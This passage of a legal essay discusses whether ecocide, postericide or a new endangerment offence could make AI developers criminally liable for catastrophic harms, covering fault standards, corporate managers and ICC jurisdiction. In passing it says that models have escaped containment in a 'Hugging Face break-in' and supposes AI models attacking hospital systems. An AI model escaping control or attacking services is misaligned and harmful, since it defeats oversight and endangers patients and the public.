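The law professor Kevin Jon Heller supports the idea of an ecocide crime but dislikes the panel's definition. In *Skeptical Thoughts on the Proposed Crime of "Ecocide" (That Isn't)* (2021), published by the law blog Opinio Juris, he objects first to the word "knowledge". The Rome Statute normally requires defendants to be virtually certain of the consequences of their acts. The panel's definition requires only awareness of a "substantial likelihood", which is closer to recklessness, as the panel acknowledges in its commentary. According to Heller, the countries that drafted the Statute overwhelmingly opposed recklessness as too low a standard for such serious crimes, and allowed it only in the rules on child soldiers and on superiors' responsibility for subordinates. He thinks the panel should have argued openly for another exception.

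The panel chose the lower standard because requiring near-certainty would exclude people who see that a disaster is likely and go ahead anyway. This matters even more for AI, since hardly any developer would release a model they were certain would cause a catastrophe.

Heller's second objection is to the word "wanton". It would require prosecutors to prove that the defendant realised the damage would be excessive compared with the benefits, which he considers nearly impossible. He also objects in principle to excusing the destruction of nature whenever humans gain enough from it. In a later post on the law blog Völkerrechtsblog, he described adopting the definition as little more than "international-law greenwashing".

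Kate Mackintosh, a deputy chair of the panel, defends the balancing test in *The ICC Should Recognize Ecocide as an International Crime* (2021) with the example of desperately needed housing. Some lawful projects are worth building even though they harm the environment, and the law needs a way to separate them from reckless ones. This argument is a better reply to the objection of principle than to the one about proof. As a compromise for anyone who wants to keep the test, Heller suggests asking whether a reasonable person would have known that the damage was clearly excessive. Prosecutors would then not need to prove what the defendant thought about the balance.

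### Postericide

In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposes an international crime for even larger disasters. She calls it postericide and defines it as intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". She counts humanity as near extinction if a process is under way that would wipe it out unless stopped. A person commits postericide through conduct of a type that starts such a process or makes it worse.

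Her definition makes it a crime to create a danger of extinction, which matters because no court would be left to try anyone after an extinction. Even under this definition, prosecutors would have to act before the process had gone far.

To prove postericide, prosecutors would not have to show that the defendant's particular act was dangerous. McKinnon compares the crime to drunk driving, where it is enough that the driver was over the limit. But legislators can set an alcohol limit by studying how often drivers kill people after drinking different amounts. No such statistics exist for extinction, so somebody would have to decide which types of conduct to ban without that evidence.

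She does not think prosecutors need a precise probability. Following the philosopher Henry Shue, she argues that we should ignore the exact odds of a disaster, above a minimum level, if it meets three conditions:

1. The possible loss is massive.
2. The disaster is reasonably likely, because we understand how it would happen and the conditions for it are building up.
3. Preventing it would not cost too much.

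Climate change meets the second condition fairly well, and both of McKinnon's worked examples are about the climate. She lists AI among possible technological catastrophes, for which she says there is far less evidence and reliable theory, so by her standard a prosecution over AI would be harder to justify. The Hugging Face break-in has since shown that models can escape containment, but not how an escape would lead to extinction.

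McKinnon gives two main reasons for making postericide an international crime. The first is that international criminal law exists partly to protect basic human rights when governments fail to. People cannot enjoy those rights without lasting security, and near extinction would take that security from everyone. The second draws on Antony Duff's view that a criminal trial calls a person to answer to their community. When a crime endangers everyone, that community is humanity, including people not yet born.

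For these reasons, the whole world has an interest in the crime, but a national court might still be the better place to try it. McKinnon leaves open whether to adopt the crime in practice. She worries that doing so could make international criminal law more fragile, or lead powerful people to hide their activities and so increase the danger. AI developers could hide theirs more easily than fossil fuel companies, since they can run a model entirely on their own computers.

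In The New Institute's interview *What is hope to you?*, she doubts that making postericide a real offence is "the real prize". Most people responsible for genocide never face trial at the ICC, but the concept of genocide has changed how people think about mass killing. She hopes postericide might do the same. That would be worth something, but a chief executive has much less to fear from disapproval alone than from prison.

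*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a convention against "omnicide", the intentional destruction of humanity. It argues that new technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses make such a convention urgent. The convention could cover a cult that used AI to design a deadly virus, but it would not cover a developer who takes a reckless risk and hopes that nobody will die.

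### Adapting the ecocide definition to AI

Ecocide would rarely fit an AI case. A model that shut down hospital computers would not damage the environment in any ordinary sense, although one that released toxic waste might. A treaty could instead keep the structure of the panel's definition but replace environmental damage with mass death or the loss of essential services.

The developer in case 1 acted unlawfully by skipping a required test, but the managers did not know of a substantial likelihood of harm, so they would be innocent. In case 2 they broke no rule, so prosecutors would have to prove that the launch was wanton and that the engineers' memo pointed to likely deaths. Cases 3 and 4 would be the same crime, because the definition does not require deaths. If a statute set the danger threshold, the launch was unlawful and nobody would need to weigh its benefits. If only company policy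 set the threshold, the outcome would depend on that balancing test.

AI developers could exploit that test more easily than a mining company could. A manager who sincerely expects AI to cure cancer may never believe that a few hundred deaths would be excessive. A treaty could reduce this problem by counting only the benefits of launching when the managers did rather than later. In case 3 they could have waited for the safeguards, so the relevant benefit is what the world gained from having the model a few months earlier. Heller's reasonable-person version would also help, because the result would no longer depend on the managers' own optimism.

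Scientific disagreement would make knowledge hard to prove. A manager who has heard one expert estimate the risk of mass death at 5% and another at 0.1% knows that they disagree, but it is doubtful that she knows of a "substantial likelihood". Even 5% might be too low, since the panel also refers to a "high likelihood" in its commentary. The standard suits cases like a dam that will probably burst, but it would probably exclude a chief executive who sees a 1% chance of killing a million people.

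The drafters could let the required probability fall as the possible death toll rises. If they set the threshold at 50 expected deaths, a 50% chance of killing 100 people would meet it, and so would a 0.005% chance of killing a million. But prosecutors could hardly prove a probability as small as 0.005% beyond reasonable doubt.

The panel's fault element also needs clarifying, because the panel equates recklessness with *dolus eventualis*, the continental standard that Italy's *dolo* includes. Heller points out that recklessness requires only awareness of the risk, not acceptance of the outcome. A chief executive who sees the danger and sincerely hopes to avoid it is reckless, but she might escape conviction under the continental standard.

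Governments can act on weaker evidence than criminal courts can. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already obliges states to address severe risks from AI, even without conclusive evidence of how probable they are. This duty applies to governments and does not create a crime that individuals can commit. It could help prosecutors, however, because a dangerous practice that a government had banned as a precaution would be "unlawful" for the purposes of the treaty. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the practice was dangerous and that the defendant knew it.

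### Companies and their managers

The ICC tries only individuals, so it could not fine a frontier developer or order it to withdraw a model. Supporters of the ecocide amendment see this as an advantage. Inquirer's *Prosecuting ecocide* argues that the prospect of being tried alongside war criminals would worry managers, because companies depend on their reputation and on investors' confidence. AI executives who are constantly raising money might well share that worry.

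Knowledge of a danger is often spread across a company, and the chief executive may never have seen the engineers' memo about it. The Rome Statute's rule on superiors would help a little, because under it a civilian superior can be responsible if she consciously disregarded information clearly showing that her subordinates were committing crimes. But the subordinates must have committed the crime, so prosecutors would still have to find one who knew of the danger and went ahead.

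### Countries outside the Court

The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, are not members of the ICC. The Court can normally try a non-member's citizens for crimes committed on a member's territory. If an American company's AI model attacked London hospitals, prosecutors could point to the deaths in Britain. Without an attack, they would have to argue that the company had committed a crime in Britain merely by creating a danger there.

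An amendment adding a new crime applies only to members that accept it, and Heller expects the countries most likely to commit ecocide to refuse. When members added new war crimes in 2010 and 2017, they also recorded an understanding that non-members would get the same protection as members that had not accepted the change. If they did the same for an AI crime, the Court could not prosecute American managers for it, even if they worked in London.

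The United States has already sanctioned several of the Court's officials, including its president, according to *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026). Because of the sanctions and visa restrictions, member states moved their 2026 annual meeting from New York to The Hague (ICC, *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties*, 2026). Charging an American AI executive would probably worsen the Court's conflict with the United States.

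A crime that binds only some countries can also be unfair. Opinio Juris' *The Time to Criminalize Ecocide Is Here* (2024) warns that an ecocide amendment would further fragment a weak system, and Hamilton (2025) fears that prosecutors would use it against already marginalised people. An AI crime might similarly apply to a small developer in a member country but leave the largest companies free to take much greater risks.

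A treaty could instead require each country to prosecute the crime in its own courts. *Criminalising Catastrophe* (Mehta, 2026) discusses a proposal to do this for environmental destruction by including it in a planned convention on crimes against humanity. National courts could take many more cases than the ICC, which Mehta describes as an under-resourced court of last resort. But a crime against humanity has to be part of an attack on civilians, so it would not cover a developer who hopes nobody gets hurt. A separate crime would avoid such requirements. Killean makes this point about ecocide in *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question*.

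An AI treaty could therefore define a separate endangerment offence and leave national courts to enforce it. Those courts could also fine companies and order them to shut models down. The treaty would be much less effective without the United States and China, but a member country whose law covered deployments abroad could still arrest a visiting executive.
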